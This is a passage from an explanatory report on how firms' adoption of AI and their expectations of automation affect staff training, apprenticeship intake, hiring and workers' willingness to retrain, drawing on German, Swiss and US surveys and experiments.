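More training for high-skilled employees could even include successful upskilling. BIBB asks about the tasks employees perform, not their qualifications, so a firm may move a tax clerk from the skilled to the high-skilled group when the clerk stops entering invoices and starts handling difficult cases. The data would then show more training for high-skilled employees, even though the training went to the clerk whose old work the software had taken over. Records that follow individual workers could distinguish this from a firm that trains its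 analysts and neglects its clerks, but the BIBB panel has only totals for each firm.

### More apprentices, but no clear change in hiring

The increase in apprentices is the most consistent result in both analyses. In the article, firms that take apprentices hired about 14% more of them after adopting AI, and most of the rise came immediately. For a firm that usually takes two a year, that is roughly one more every three or four years. The fixed-effects estimate for the same period is about 7%. Among firms that adopted AI in 2023, the increase was about a third. Muehlemann suggests this may reflect the arrival of large language models, but there is only one year of data on these firms.

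The estimate uses the logarithm of the number of apprentices hired, so it leaves out years in which a firm hired none. If some firms hired apprentices in fewer years after adopting AI, the average for the remaining years could rise without any increase in the total. Muehlemann found no significant change in whether firms take apprentices, but those estimates decline over time. The panel also doesn't show whether firms took more apprentices because they expected AI to change their work. Researchers in Switzerland studied something closer to that question in an experiment on training places.

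There is little solid evidence that adopters hired more people who already had the skills the firms needed. In the raw data, high-skilled workers made up 23.5% of new hires at firms using AI in 2019 and 55.7% in 2023, compared with 19.4% at other firms in 2023. The working paper attributed part of such a shift to AI, particularly at small and medium-sized firms, where the high-skilled share of hires rose by 6.8 points while the skilled share fell. But the article found no significant change in how many people firms hired or lost, or in the skill levels of either group. Its sample included so few adopters that it could have missed a moderate effect. A stable separation rate could also hide a shift from quits to dismissals.

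Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that AI chatbots had near-zero effects on employment at Danish workplaces as of 2024, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

### What employers say they have done

The German data end in 2023, when few firms had used generative AI for long. For later years, the best sources are surveys of employers about what they have changed because of AI. Every August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they used AI in their business processes in the past six months. Firms that used it only to search for information don't count as users. The users then report whether they retrained staff, laid people off or changed their hiring as a result. The figures below for service firms come from the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026)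 and *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), except for the 2024 retraining share, which comes from Fortune (2025).

| Service firms | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Used AI | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| *Of those using AI:* | | | |
| Retrained staff | 24% | 35% | Just over a third |
| Laid people off | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer people | Not asked | 12% | 15% |

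The share of firms using AI that retrain people barely changed between 2025 and 2026, but many more firms were using AI. The share of all service firms retraining staff because of AI rose from about 6% in 2024 to 14% in 2025 and 21% in 2026. Among manufacturers using AI, the share that retrained people rose from 14% to more than 20% in the last year, and none reported layoffs. In 2026, 13% of service firms hired more people because of AI, nearly as many as hired fewer.

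What the firms call retraining is often modest. Typical subjects in 2026 were how to use chatbots, write better prompts, automate repetitive tasks and check AI output for errors. Most of it was meant to help people do their current jobs better, which is closer to upskilling than to reskilling. Some of it was informal sessions among colleagues. It may also reach few people, because only 17% of workers used AI at the median service firm that had adopted it. Firms retrained people at all levels of education, but somewhat more of those with degrees, so the better qualified seem to benefit more, as in Muehlemann's article.

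Firms also expected retraining and layoffs to be more common than they later reported. In August 2025, nearly half of firms expected to retrain workers over the next six months, and 13% of service firms expected layoffs. A year later, just over a third reported retraining workers, and 4% of service firms reported layoffs. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 survey covered February to August, and many of the firms using AI by then had only recently started.

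From November 2025 to February 2026, the US Census Bureau added questions on AI to its regular national business survey, and about 117,000 firms answered, around 10% of those contacted (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The Bureau asked firms using AI what changes they had made in the last six months in order to use it, with training among the possible answers. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, gives the question's wording and reports that most firms using AI had made no such changes. Among those that had, new workflows and training for current staff were the most common changes.

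When the Census Bureau first asked firms nationally about AI, in the winter of 2023–24, 20.8% of those using it had trained current staff to use it, while only 2.0% had hired people already trained in AI. About half had changed nothing. These firms are not directly comparable with those in later surveys, because the bureau then asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function, which brings in more firms that use it lightly.

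Training doesn't necessarily protect jobs. In the 2025–26 data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, and 66% of users relied on it solely to augment tasks. But firms that made more operational investments for AI were more likely to have cut employment. The Census Bureau's questions on operational changes cover training as well as new workflows and technology, so some firms may be training part of their staff while reducing the total. The link between investment and job cuts is a correlation across firms, and the paper's abstract does not separate training from the other investments.

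None of these surveys can show whether AI makes firms train more than they otherwise would. They include questions about AI training only for firms that use AI, and they don't record whether that training replaced other courses. If an office replaces its yearly tax-law seminar with a session on chatbots, it will report that it has trained people because of AI, though the amount of training is the same. Jarmin (2026), in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, makes the more general point for the Census Bureau that the causal effect of AI adoption is hard to identify from such surveys.

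Other large surveys of executives contain less on training. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Their main results concern AI use, productivity and employment. More than 90% of the executives said AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years. In March 2026, the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked firms for a single figure for AI spending that combined worker training with software, hardware and IT support.

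Baslandze and colleagues also count training together with subscriptions and services, so their results give only an upper limit on what a typical firm spends on training for AI. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend a total of $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $258.

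## What do employers plan when they expect tasks to be automated?

Employers who expect automation seem to plan more training for existing staff and fewer places for newcomers. Brüll and colleagues found that German tax advisors were more likely to plan training, but no more likely to plan dismissals, if they thought tax work was easier to automate. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) found that Swiss recruiters would take on fewer apprentices if technology were about to take over part of the occupation. Both teams randomised what each employer saw, which avoids the main difficulty in comparing adopters with other firms, but they mostly measured plans rather than actions.

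### What the tax advisors saw

Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll and colleagues emailed more than 80,000 addresses from Germany's official register of tax advisors and received 1,736 usable responses. The median office had nine employees. Three quarters of the respondents were self-employed, and their average age was 51. All respondents, including the control group, first saw a video about automation in which the president of their professional chamber said that ChatGPT had narrowly passed a tax clerk exam and asked whether AI would soon make the profession unemployed.

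The advisors then estimated how much of the core work technology could automate in four occupations: tax clerks, certified tax assistants, tax advisors and auditors. Nearly all of them gave lower figures than the Job-Futuromat, the rating tool described at the start (99% did so for clerks and 89% for auditors). The tool rates clerks' core work as 100% automatable, so any lower answer for clerks was an underestimate by comparison. Each advisor was then randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first group saw its estimates next to the tool's ratings for clerks and assistants, the second for advisors and auditors, and the third for all four occupations. The control group saw only its own estimates. Everyone then gave new estimates and answered questions about their office's plans.

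In the group that saw all four ratings, estimates rose by an average of 13.1 percentage points for clerks, 12.2 for assistants, 9.1 for advisors and 9.3 for auditors. These increases were too small to bring estimates close to the ratings. For an advisor who had initially put clerks at 40%, the published regression implies a rise of about 12 points, a fifth of the gap to the official 100%. Advisors who saw only the ratings for advisors and auditors also raised their estimates for clerks.

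### From beliefs to plans

Simply relating beliefs to plans would be misleading, because an advisor who likes software may both expect more automation and send more people on courses. The ratings change beliefs for a reason that has nothing to do with the advisor, which makes them what economists call an instrument. With a single belief and two groups, the calculation is

effect per point of belief = difference in plans between the groups ÷ difference in beliefs between the groups

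Suppose the ratings raise the average estimate from 40% to 50%, and the share of offices planning training from 76% to 80%. Each percentage-point increase in the estimate then raises the share planning training by 0.4 points. This calculation assumes that the ratings affect plans only by changing beliefs about automation. If some advisors say they plan training because a chart has just shown them how wrong they were, the calculation overstates the effect of beliefs.

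Brüll and colleagues study four beliefs that change together. They estimate an effect for each belief, multiply it by the average change in that belief among advisors who saw all four ratings, and add up the results.

| Outcome | Typical level without the ratings | Effect at the average change in belief |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plans training or investment on automation topics | 76% | about +5 points |
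| Plans specialised training | about 46% | +1.7 points |
| Planned hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | none detectable |
| Planned dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | none detectable |
| Plans to adopt AI tools | 71.2% | +9.4 points |
| Respondent's own chance of changing occupation | 10.96% | +1.38 points |

The wording of the questions matters for several of these results. The advisors answered yes or no to whether their company was planning "investments or further training" on automation topics for employees. An office that intended to buy ChatGPT subscriptions and train nobody could say yes. A follow-up question asked what the office was planning, and its options included hardware, software and specialised training, such as a certified course in digital accounting. Only about three quarters as many people answered the follow-up, which suggests that it went only to those who had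 said yes. The 1.7-point effect on specialised training is clearer evidence about courses than the effect on the yes-or-no question, and it is much smaller.

The advisors were asked how many people they would dismiss, and how many they would give new tasks, if automation could replace tasks. Because the question was conditional, the average of 23% for dismissals doesn't mean that offices intended to lose that share of their staff by 2027, although the figure looks alarming for an occupation in which employers struggle to find staff. The number of people they would give new tasks would be at least as informative about retraining, but the main results cover only dismissals.

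The last row is the experiment's closest measure of job mobility, and it concerns the respondents themselves. On average, they put their own chance of changing occupation at about 12% instead of 11%. Most are self-employed professionals with a licence and a client base, so their answers are little evidence of a clerk's prospects of moving. Many tax advisors also qualify as auditors after some years in practice, which would count as a change of occupation here even though it is a normal next step in the same career. Others were considering politics, consulting or retirement. A parallel experiment showed such ratings to workers, but Brüll and colleagues surveyed only employers.

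### How much of the effect is due to the ratings?

The experiment clearly changed advisors' beliefs, but it is less clear that it caused the changes in their plans. Brüll and colleagues predicted each advisor's later beliefs from the advisor's group and initial estimates, with the initial estimates contributing most of the predictive power. They then related plans to these predicted beliefs. The tables for this second step show no adjustment for initial estimates. Without that adjustment, the results partly compare advisors who already considered tax work automatable with advisors who didn't, and those views were not randomly assigned.

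The precision of the results suggests that this is what happened. The effect on specialised training is estimated from 1,046 answers, or about 260 per group, split almost evenly between yes and no. A direct comparison of two groups of that size has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, so a difference of 1.7 points could not be statistically significant. Brüll and colleagues nevertheless report that it is. They got similar figures when they checked their estimates with a second method, but that method also takes the effect from the initial estimates.

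For training plans as a whole, the standard error of a direct comparison would be about 3 points, so even a true effect of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. The published estimate is probably too high if advisors who are keen on software both expect more automation and train more people. The absence of an effect on staffing is also less certain than it looks, because a direct comparison could easily miss a change of 2 points in planned hiring or 4 points in planned dismissals. Comparing the advisors' plans across the four groups would settle what effect the ratings had, and I would put little weight on the exact figures until that is done.

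Even so, tax offices probably weren't about to dismiss their clerks. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. A government fee schedule fixes the price of many standard services, so an office that works faster earns more mainly by serving more clients, and it needs people to do that. In their comments, advisors described tax work as a "people's business" in which clients want personal explanations, and some clients still hand over a year's receipts in a box.

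The advisors' financial expectations fit this account. At the average change in belief, they expected revenue per hour of a clerk's work to grow by 7.3 points more, but planned to raise wages by only 0.3 points more. These figures share the weakness just described, and the wage question covers only the next twelve months. If the figures are roughly right, offices expect to keep most of the extra revenue from a more productive clerk. By Acemoglu and Pischke's reasoning, that gives them a motive to pay for training if the extra revenue depends on the clerk knowing how to use the software. Advisors who expected more automation were also more likely to name legal technology and prompt writing as new areas of work, so they had some idea of what the training would be for.

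### Swiss recruiters and their apprentices

The Swiss experiment presented employers with a much more definite prospect. Gschwendt and Schilter surveyed recruiters at over 2,800 firms that train people in more than 100 occupations. Gschwendt, Schilter and Wolter (2024) had registered the design in *The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training* the day before the survey was due to start. Each recruiter was asked to imagine that an internal analysis had found that nothing would change for two, four or six years, and that technology would then automate 20%, 40% or 60% of a specialist's tasks in the occupation for which the firm trained apprentices. Each recruiter saw three of the nine possible scenarios, chosen at random, and stated for each the percentage by which the firm would reduce the number of apprentices starting that year.

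Recruiters planned larger cuts when technology would take over more tasks and when it would do so sooner. The cuts were markedly larger in routine-intensive occupations, in occupations more exposed to AI, and at large firms.

The timing of automation matters because most Swiss apprenticeships take three or four years. If automation arrives in two years, an apprentice who starts now will qualify for a job that has already changed. If it arrives in six, the firm gets two or three years of skilled work before the job changes. The €3,000 course discussed earlier poses the same problem, but with an apprenticeship the firm must wait several years for most of the return.

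Some firms recover the cost of training apprentices during the apprenticeship, through the apprentices' work. Gschwendet and colleagues call this a profit motive. Firms with an investment motive lose money during the apprenticeship in the hope of keeping a trained worker. The researchers expected firms with a profit motive to cut more. The larger cuts at large firms fit that prediction, since they treat small firms in their registered plan as more likely to have an investment motive. But there is a simpler explanation, which they also anticipated in the plan. A workshop that takes one apprentice a year can only take the apprentice or not, so it can't cut its intake by 20%. Many small firms will therefore report no change where a large one would report a small cut.

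The random scenarios reliably show how much more firms would cut at 60% than at 20%, or after two years than after six. They are less informative about the average cut because the registered design contains no scenario without automation, so recruiters had to estimate how many apprentices they would otherwise have taken. Everyone also saw three scenarios in a row, so some may have given a larger figure for a more drastic scenario mainly to be consistent.

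### Cutting places while specialists are still needed

A firm may take fewer apprentices because it will need fewer specialists, or because training them has become less attractive even though it will still need them. Gschwendt and Schilter call the second an "erosion of the training pipeline". In simplified form,

reduction in training = reduction due to lower demand for specialists + pipeline erosion

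Suppose a firm usually takes ten apprentices a year and expects to need 20% fewer specialists. If it reduced training in proportion, it would take eight. If it takes only seven, one of the three lost places is due to pipeline erosion.

In the Swiss experiment, pipeline erosion accounts for less than a third of the average reduction. The rest comes from firms that expect to need fewer people in the occupation. That part is useful information for school leavers, since an apprenticeship in a shrinking occupation may be a poor choice. Pipeline erosion is more worrying because firms will later look for specialists whom nobody has trained. Its share of the reduction is substantially larger when technology takes over a high proportion of tasks, and in routine-intensive and AI-exposed occupations.

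The split is hard to make precisely. The registered plan lists only one outcome, the reduction in apprenticeships, so Gschwendt and Schilter must have used further information to measure demand for specialists. The proportional rule in my example is also too simple. A firm with 100 specialists that replaces ten a year and soon needs only 80 could stop training for two years without running short of specialists. Its intake would temporarily fall by 100%, although demand fell by only 20%, and none of the fall in intake would be erosion. Whether the share is a quarter or a tenth could depend on how one treats such cases.

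Why would a firm stop training people it needs? An apprentice usually pays for part of the training by doing simple work at low pay, and if software does that work, the firm loses this contribution. *Training in the Age of AI*, a theoretical working paper from the Kellogg School of Management, formalises the argument with what it calls the expertise leverage ratio:

expertise leverage ratio = value of a graduate working with AI ÷ output of AI alone

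In that model, apprenticeships are certain to be at least as profitable as before AI if the ratio is above Euler's number, about 2.72. Suppose AI alone produces work worth €40,000 a year. If a fully trained clerk using it produces €120,000, the ratio is 3 and the apprenticeship remains viable. If the clerk produces only €80,000, the ratio is 2 and the apprenticeship may be less profitable than before, although it may still be worthwhile. AI that replaces beginners is therefore less of a threat to training if it also makes experts much more productive.

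### Which beginners' work would managers give to AI?

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports a newer German experiment that tested whether managers distinguish between kinds of beginners' work. It used a quarterly business survey run by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. Managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy responded between June and August 2026. The information economy includes tax consultants, which helps connect this experiment to the survey of tax advisors, though the ZEW survey covers only firms with at least five employees.

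All the managers imagined that their firm had a lasting need for more capacity in typical entry-level work. A random half imagined standardised work, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries, while the rest imagined work that required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. All the managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

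Managers' average willingness to use AI was 3.21 for standardised work and about half a point lower for complex work. They also rated having a person check the AI's output as slightly more important for complex work, although the rating was already 4.32 out of 5 for standardised work. Unlike the results for the tax advisors, the difference in willingness is nearly the same size when the two groups are compared directly, so it is an effect of the task description.

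This fits the idea that it is an apprentice's simple work that is vulnerable to automation. It also suggests that firms could respond by giving beginners more demanding work from the start, though that requires more supervision and beginners may not be ready for it. Rost and Stephany asked about hiring, not training, so we don't know how many firms would do this.

Before seeing either task description, the managers also said how they expected the availability of AI to affect hiring over the next two years. About 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level employees and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced employees, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% more. This contradicts Rost and Stephany's prediction that firms would want more experienced people to supervise AI. More managers expected to reduce hiring than to increase it for both groups, but the gap was smaller for experienced employees.

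Nearly two thirds of managers expected no effect on either group. These shares are of firms, not jobs, so a few firms that hire many beginners could offset a larger number that each hire one fewer. As in Switzerland, large firms were the most likely to expect a reduction. In the information economy, 43% of firms with at least 100 employees expected to hire fewer beginners.

### Keeping the clerk and not taking the apprentice

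The German and Swiss results are compatible because an employer can train its current staff and hire fewer apprentices in the same year. A tax office that dismisses a clerk pays severance and loses the clerk's knowledge of the clients. Not advertising an apprenticeship has no immediate cost, and no current employee loses a job. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that employers use entry positions to screen people and build a pool for promotion. If technology does the entrants' work, firms may offer fewer of these positions while keeping experienced staff. Firms can also let the youngest group shrink gradually by not replacing those who leave.

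The two groups of employers were also given very different information. The tax advisors learned only what technology could do, and could reasonably conclude that their own office would change little. The Swiss recruiters could not, because they were told that automation would happen at their firm, when it would happen and how much of the job it would affect. If the tax advisors had read that software would take over 60% of their clerks' tasks in two years, they might have planned for fewer clerks too.

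The samples also differ by sector. Tax offices are small, the law reserves part of their work for licensed advisors, and clerks are scarce. An advisor who expects to be unable to replace a clerk has a strong reason to train the current one. The Swiss sample includes large firms and many occupations in which none of this applies, and the large firms planned the biggest reductions.

The two experiments differ in all of these ways at once, so it is impossible to tell from them which difference matters most. Rost and Stephany's survey comes closer to a fair comparison, because each manager answered for both beginners and experienced people at the same firm. The gap between the two answers was significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This supports the view that newcomers bear more of the adjustment, but it doesn't show that existing staff are safe. Experienced people whom the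 firm decides not to hire are job seekers too, and may have lost a job to automation elsewhere.

Researchers would learn more by giving the same employers a scenario with a set time frame and asking about both current staff and apprentices. For example, they could ask how many clerks a firm would retrain, dismiss or move, and how many apprentices it would take on, if software took over 40% of clerks' tasks in four years. The answers would show whether firms train current staff instead of newcomers or make the two decisions for different reasons.

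### What employers went on to do

Brüll and colleagues checked some of the advisors' answers against their behaviour. Advisors who hadn't heard of AI tools made for tax work could ask for a link to a page about them. Higher automation beliefs raised clicks by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, from a level of 81% that left little room for an increase. A click also shows curiosity but, unlike adopting the software, takes no money and almost no time. Brüll and colleagues cite work by Menkhoff that found stated plans to adopt AI eventually came true in other German industries. This is better evidence, but it is also about technology rather than training.

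To measure hiring, Brüll and colleagues linked the survey to job advertisements that the Federal Employment Agency collected from April to August 2025. The estimated effect on whether an office posted a vacancy was 0.15 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.19 to +0.50. They conclude that this excludes even moderate effects. But only 1.3% of offices in the control group, about six, posted a vacancy, so an increase of 0.50 points would raise that share by more than a third.

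The advertisements also seem to miss most hiring. An office with nine employees that plans to hire the equivalent of 13.6% of its staff over three years would hire about 1.2 people, or 0.14 in any four months. If every hire needed an advertisement, roughly one in seven such offices would have posted one over that period. Perhaps most of them recruit through personal contacts, the matching by name and address failed to find their advertisements, or the plans were too optimistic. In any of these cases, the check can't establish that the advisors' hiring plans were accurate.

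Nothing comparable exists for the training plans, the most important result here. They may somewhat overstate how much training will happen, because in the New York Fed's surveys fewer firms reported retraining people than had expected to a year earlier. An advisor can say yes to training in a ten-minute survey without choosing a course, setting aside money or finding a week when the clerk can be away.

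The Swiss plans are harder to check, because they depend on scenarios that may never come true. In one recent summer, Swiss firms offered 87,000 apprenticeships, according to the news site Nau.ch. That was practically unchanged from the year before, with 12% of firms offering more places and 8% fewer. These figures don't refute the experiment, which concerns what firms would do if they expected technology to take over 20% or more of a specialist's tasks within a few years. Most firms presumably didn't expect that. The same may be true of the German firms in BIBB's panel that took on more apprentices after adopting AI, since using an AI tool somewhere in the business is a much smaller change than any of the Swiss scenarios.

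Some planned cuts would also have little effect on the number of apprentices, because firms already fail to fill many places. Swissinfo, citing an official survey, reported that one in four apprenticeships in Swiss construction remained vacant in the summer of 2025. In an office occupation with many applicants, withdrawing a place is more likely to leave someone without an apprenticeship.

Advertisements for entry-level jobs have fallen more steeply than apprenticeships. Reuters' *Fewer job offers for junior roles due to AI, Swiss study shows* (2026) reports an analysis by the job portal jobs.ch, which found that entry-level jobs' share of all advertisements was 32% lower in 2025 than the average for 2019 to 2022. Marketing, administration, finance and IT were among the worst affected. The data come from three job platforms (The Next Web, *Swiss study finds fewer job ads for career starters*),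 so they may partly reflect changes in who advertises there. The business federation economiesuisse disputes that AI caused the decline and argues that AI creates additional entry-level jobs. It has an interest in the matter because it represents employers, but a fall since 2022 is weak evidence about AI, because much else changed in those years.

One of those changes was working from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. By 2025, the share of juniors among new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points in occupations much more exposed to generative AI. The same was true of occupations much better suited to working from home, and the two groups largely overlap. Employers may have become reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't easily supervise at a distance, in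 which case a change that began before generative AI would be wrongly attributed to it.

Managers may also attribute to AI decisions they would have made anyway. Among firms with falling revenue that expected further falls, 42% told Rost and Stephany that AI would reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Struggling firms could be keener to save labour with AI, but it is at least as likely that they were going to hire fewer people anyway and cited AI because the question asked about it.

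## Do workers in automatable jobs want training, and do they get it?

Workers in highly automatable jobs expect to train less than other workers, and in Germany they are about 15 percentage points less likely to take part in training. But most workers say they would accept a course their employer paid for, which suggests that low participation has more to do with what firms offer than with what workers want.

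### Telling workers their occupation's rating

Most German workers underestimate how much of their occupation could be automated, at least by the official Job-Futuromat ratings. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023, *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*) asked 3,012 employed people in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, what share of their occupation's core tasks technology could perform. Two thirds answered more than five percentage points below the official rating, and about a fifth answered more than five points above it. Workers in occupations rated at 50% or more were furthest off, with a median estimate of 30% against a median rating of 75%. In the other occupations, the median estimate was 20% and the median rating 25%.

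The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group the rating for their occupation and asked everyone how much of their own job technology could do. In highly automatable occupations, the average answer was 30% without the rating and 43% with it. The ratings for these occupations average about 77%, so seeing them closed only a little over a quarter of the gap. Some workers may have distrusted the rating, while others may have known that they do work outside the list of core tasks.

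Finally, everyone estimated how likely they were in the next two years to take at least 120 hours of further training, typically for their current job (upskilling), and how likely they were to train for a different occupation in that time (reskilling).

| Average stated likelihood | Upskilling | Reskilling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highly automatable occupations, without the rating | 37.6% | 25.6% |
| Effect of the rating | +4.6 points | +5.2 points |
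| Other occupations, without the rating | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Effect of the rating | −0.1 points (not significant) | +1.5 points (not significant) |

Lergetporer and colleagues report that the rating closed 95.5% of the gap in upskilling between the two groups and all of the gap in reskilling. The 95.5% is a share of the 5.0-point gap that remains after adjusting for differences in age, income and other characteristics. The rating closed about three quarters of the unadjusted gap of 6.5 points. Both figures are imprecise, because the margin of error for the narrowing runs from less than 1 point to almost 9, and the narrowing is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The increase among workers in highly automatable occupations remains significant after that correction. It is therefore fairly certain that the rating made these workers more inclined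 to train, but not that it brought them level with other workers.

Both the informed and the uninformed workers probably overstated how likely they were to train. The researchers chose 120 hours because Germany's Employment Agency can subsidise courses longer than that, but the average course inside a German firm lasts 29 hours. It seems unlikely that around 40% of workers will spend three full weeks on training within two years. This matters less for the effect of the rating, since both groups presumably exaggerate.

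It is more concerning that respondents who had seen their rating were no more likely than the rest to read more about courses, providers and funding when offered the chance at the end of the survey. This was the only step respondents could take on the spot, and only 38.6% took it. Some may have felt they already knew enough, but someone who has just become more serious about a three-week course might be expected to look at how to pay for it.

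The rating also had no clear effect on which occupation people would choose if they retrained. Among workers in highly automatable occupations who weren't shown the rating, the chosen occupations had an average automation potential of 49%, close to the 51% average for all occupations in the sample. That is roughly what we would expect if workers ignored automation potential when choosing. Seeing the rating didn't lower the average, perhaps because people learned only about their own occupation. A tax clerk who sees a rating of 100% knows there is a reason to leave, but not whether payroll administration or nursing would be safer.

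Whether people prefer upskilling or reskilling seems to depend on how much of their occupation they expect to remain. Among uninformed workers, the stated likelihood of upskilling rose with the estimated automation potential up to about 50% and fell beyond it, while the likelihood of reskilling kept rising. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because getting better at an occupation is of little use if machines will soon do most of it. The pattern may also help explain why the rating increased upskilling as well as reskilling, since informed workers still thought, on average, that technology could do less than half of their job.

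The effect came from people under 60 and from those without the school-leaving certificate that gives access to university. The likelihood of upskilling rose by 4.4 percentage points among workers without the certificate, while better-educated workers didn't respond. Less-educated workers tend to be in more automatable occupations, so this largely repeats the earlier result.

### When fear leads people to move instead

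Other studies find a weaker link, or no link, between automation and the wish to train. They differ in what people learned or feared, and in whether the researchers measured intentions or behaviour.

Innocenti and Golin (2022) surveyed people in 16 countries. According to Lergetporer and colleagues, 30% of respondents worried about machines or algorithms replacing them, and those who worried more were also more likely to intend to train. This agrees with the German experiment, but fear may not be the cause, because someone who follows technology news may both worry more and be more interested in training.

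In an experiment, Golin and Rauh (2022) told people the probability that they would lose their job. The information had only limited effects on intentions to retrain. A probability of job loss is more frightening than a share of automatable tasks, but less useful for deciding what to learn. If clerks hear that technology can do 80% of their occupation's tasks, they can ask what the other 20% are. Hearing only that the job may disappear, they might just as reasonably look for another employer, join a union or hope for better unemployment benefits as retrain.

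Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested the opposite kind of message, one that should reassure people. In early 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the US and Germany. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment overall, and over a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves within five years. One randomly chosen group then read that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, with a study of industrial robots in 17 countries as evidence. Another group read that robots had shifted employment from less qualified to more qualified workers.

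The first message reduced concern about overall unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, and the second had little effect. According to Lergetporer and colleagues, who summarise an earlier version of the study, the reassuring message did not change what people said they would do in the labour market, including whether they would take part in further training. If worry about mass unemployment were a strong motive for training, reassurance should have made people less willing to train. But the message was about the whole economy, and a clerk can accept that robots have not reduced total employment and still expect software to take over bookkeeping. The result therefore does not rule out that information about a person's own job affects their willingness to train.

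Bachmann and Klauser's *How do workers react to increased job loss fears?* is the most relevant study for the claim that automation drives both upskilling and job mobility, because it follows both responses. It found that workers who became more afraid of losing their job were more likely to change jobs and occupations afterwards, but no more likely to take part in training. Workers more exposed to import competition were more afraid, while those more exposed to robots were slightly less afraid.

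This can be reconciled with the experiment on ratings, because Bachmann and Klauser studied participation, while Lergetporer and colleagues asked about intentions. Workers who fear losing their jobs can apply elsewhere more easily than they can train, since a course during working hours needs their employer's permission and an application does not. They may also be most afraid when their employer is doing badly, which is when it is least likely to pay for courses and they have the most reason to leave. Learning that their occupation is automatable gives workers less reason to look for the same job elsewhere, since the occupation has the same rating at every employer.

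### Who misses out on training

The main German evidence on whether these workers get training comes from *The effect of automation technology on workers' training participation* (Heß, Janssen and Leber, 2023). Workers whose jobs exposed them to replacement by automation were 15 percentage points less likely to train than unexposed workers. The gap was especially large among men and among medium-skilled workers, who in Germany have mostly completed an apprenticeship. It arose mainly because exposed workers received less training in information technology and in soft skills such as communication.

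Those are roughly the skills that exposed workers would need if their jobs changed. Danish firms that automated asked for more soft skills, though mainly from managers and professionals. A clerk who used to enter invoices has to learn the software that now reads them. Part of the IT gap may be harmless, because a machine operator who never uses an office computer doesn't need a spreadsheet course for their current job.

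Heß, Janssen and Leber (2019), in *Digitization and on-the-job training*, earlier found a similar gap between workers with many and few routine tasks. Lergetporer and colleagues report that, in that study, 27% of workers with the most routine work took part in training, compared with 41% of those with less. Education and other individual characteristics did not explain the gap, but differences in companies' training policies and employers' financial support explained a large part of it. According to a summary by the Maastricht research centre ROA, a related chapter written with Silke Anger also found that employers' financial support accounts for most of the difference. The three publications share most of their authors, so they are not independent confirmations.

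The gap also varies by country. TECHNEQUALITY, a European research project on technology and inequality, used an international survey of adults to compare attendance at job-related courses across countries. Workers with routine tasks were less likely to attend in 14 countries, including Germany, after the researchers allowed for differences between individuals and workplaces. In the remaining countries, this link was absent or reversed. Routine work therefore doesn't in itself prevent training, and how countries or their firms organise it must matter too.

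### Unwilling workers or missing offers?

People in exposed jobs may train less because their firms don't offer them training, or because they don't expect it to benefit them and turn it down. Heß and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found that the gap in participation consists almost entirely of courses that firms finance, and that exposed workers receive less support from their firms, financial or otherwise.

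That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a worker takes a firm-financed course only if the firm offers it and the worker accepts. Within-company training makes up 72% of further training in Germany, so most of the gap would appear in firm-financed courses even if exposed workers were simply less keen. The fact that other courses show hardly any gap is stronger evidence, because workers with no interest in learning should also pay for fewer courses themselves. But if they badly wanted training and their firms refused it, one might expect them to pay for more courses, and they don't seem to do that either.

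People who change occupation provide better evidence. Heß and colleagues found that workers who left highly exposed occupations increased their training. Their education and character can hardly have changed much, so the new job must have given them more opportunity or more reason to learn. Introductory courses could explain some of the increase, but people who entered exposed occupations also started new jobs, and they trained consistently less.

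In the experiment with the ratings, Lergetporer and colleagues asked how likely people were to train, which depends on opportunity as well as willingness. A clerk who wants to take a course but expects the boss to refuse should give a low figure. The researchers also asked what share of their wage people would give up during a course of at least 120 hours outside the company, which is a closer measure of willingness. Among uninformed participants, workers in highly automatable occupations would have given up 9.0% on average. After adjustment for income and other characteristics, the figure for other workers was 0.4 percentage points higher, well within the margin of error. So workers in highly automatable occupations thought they were less likely to train, but they were about as willing as other workers to pay for it.

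Of all respondents, 45% said money kept them from training, 45% cited a lack of support from their employer, and 35% cited time. Still, 77% agreed that training helps people keep pace with structural change. Public funding may not make up for the lack of money and employer support, because almost 40% did not want to take courses offered by the Employment Agency, which many Germans associate with unemployment.

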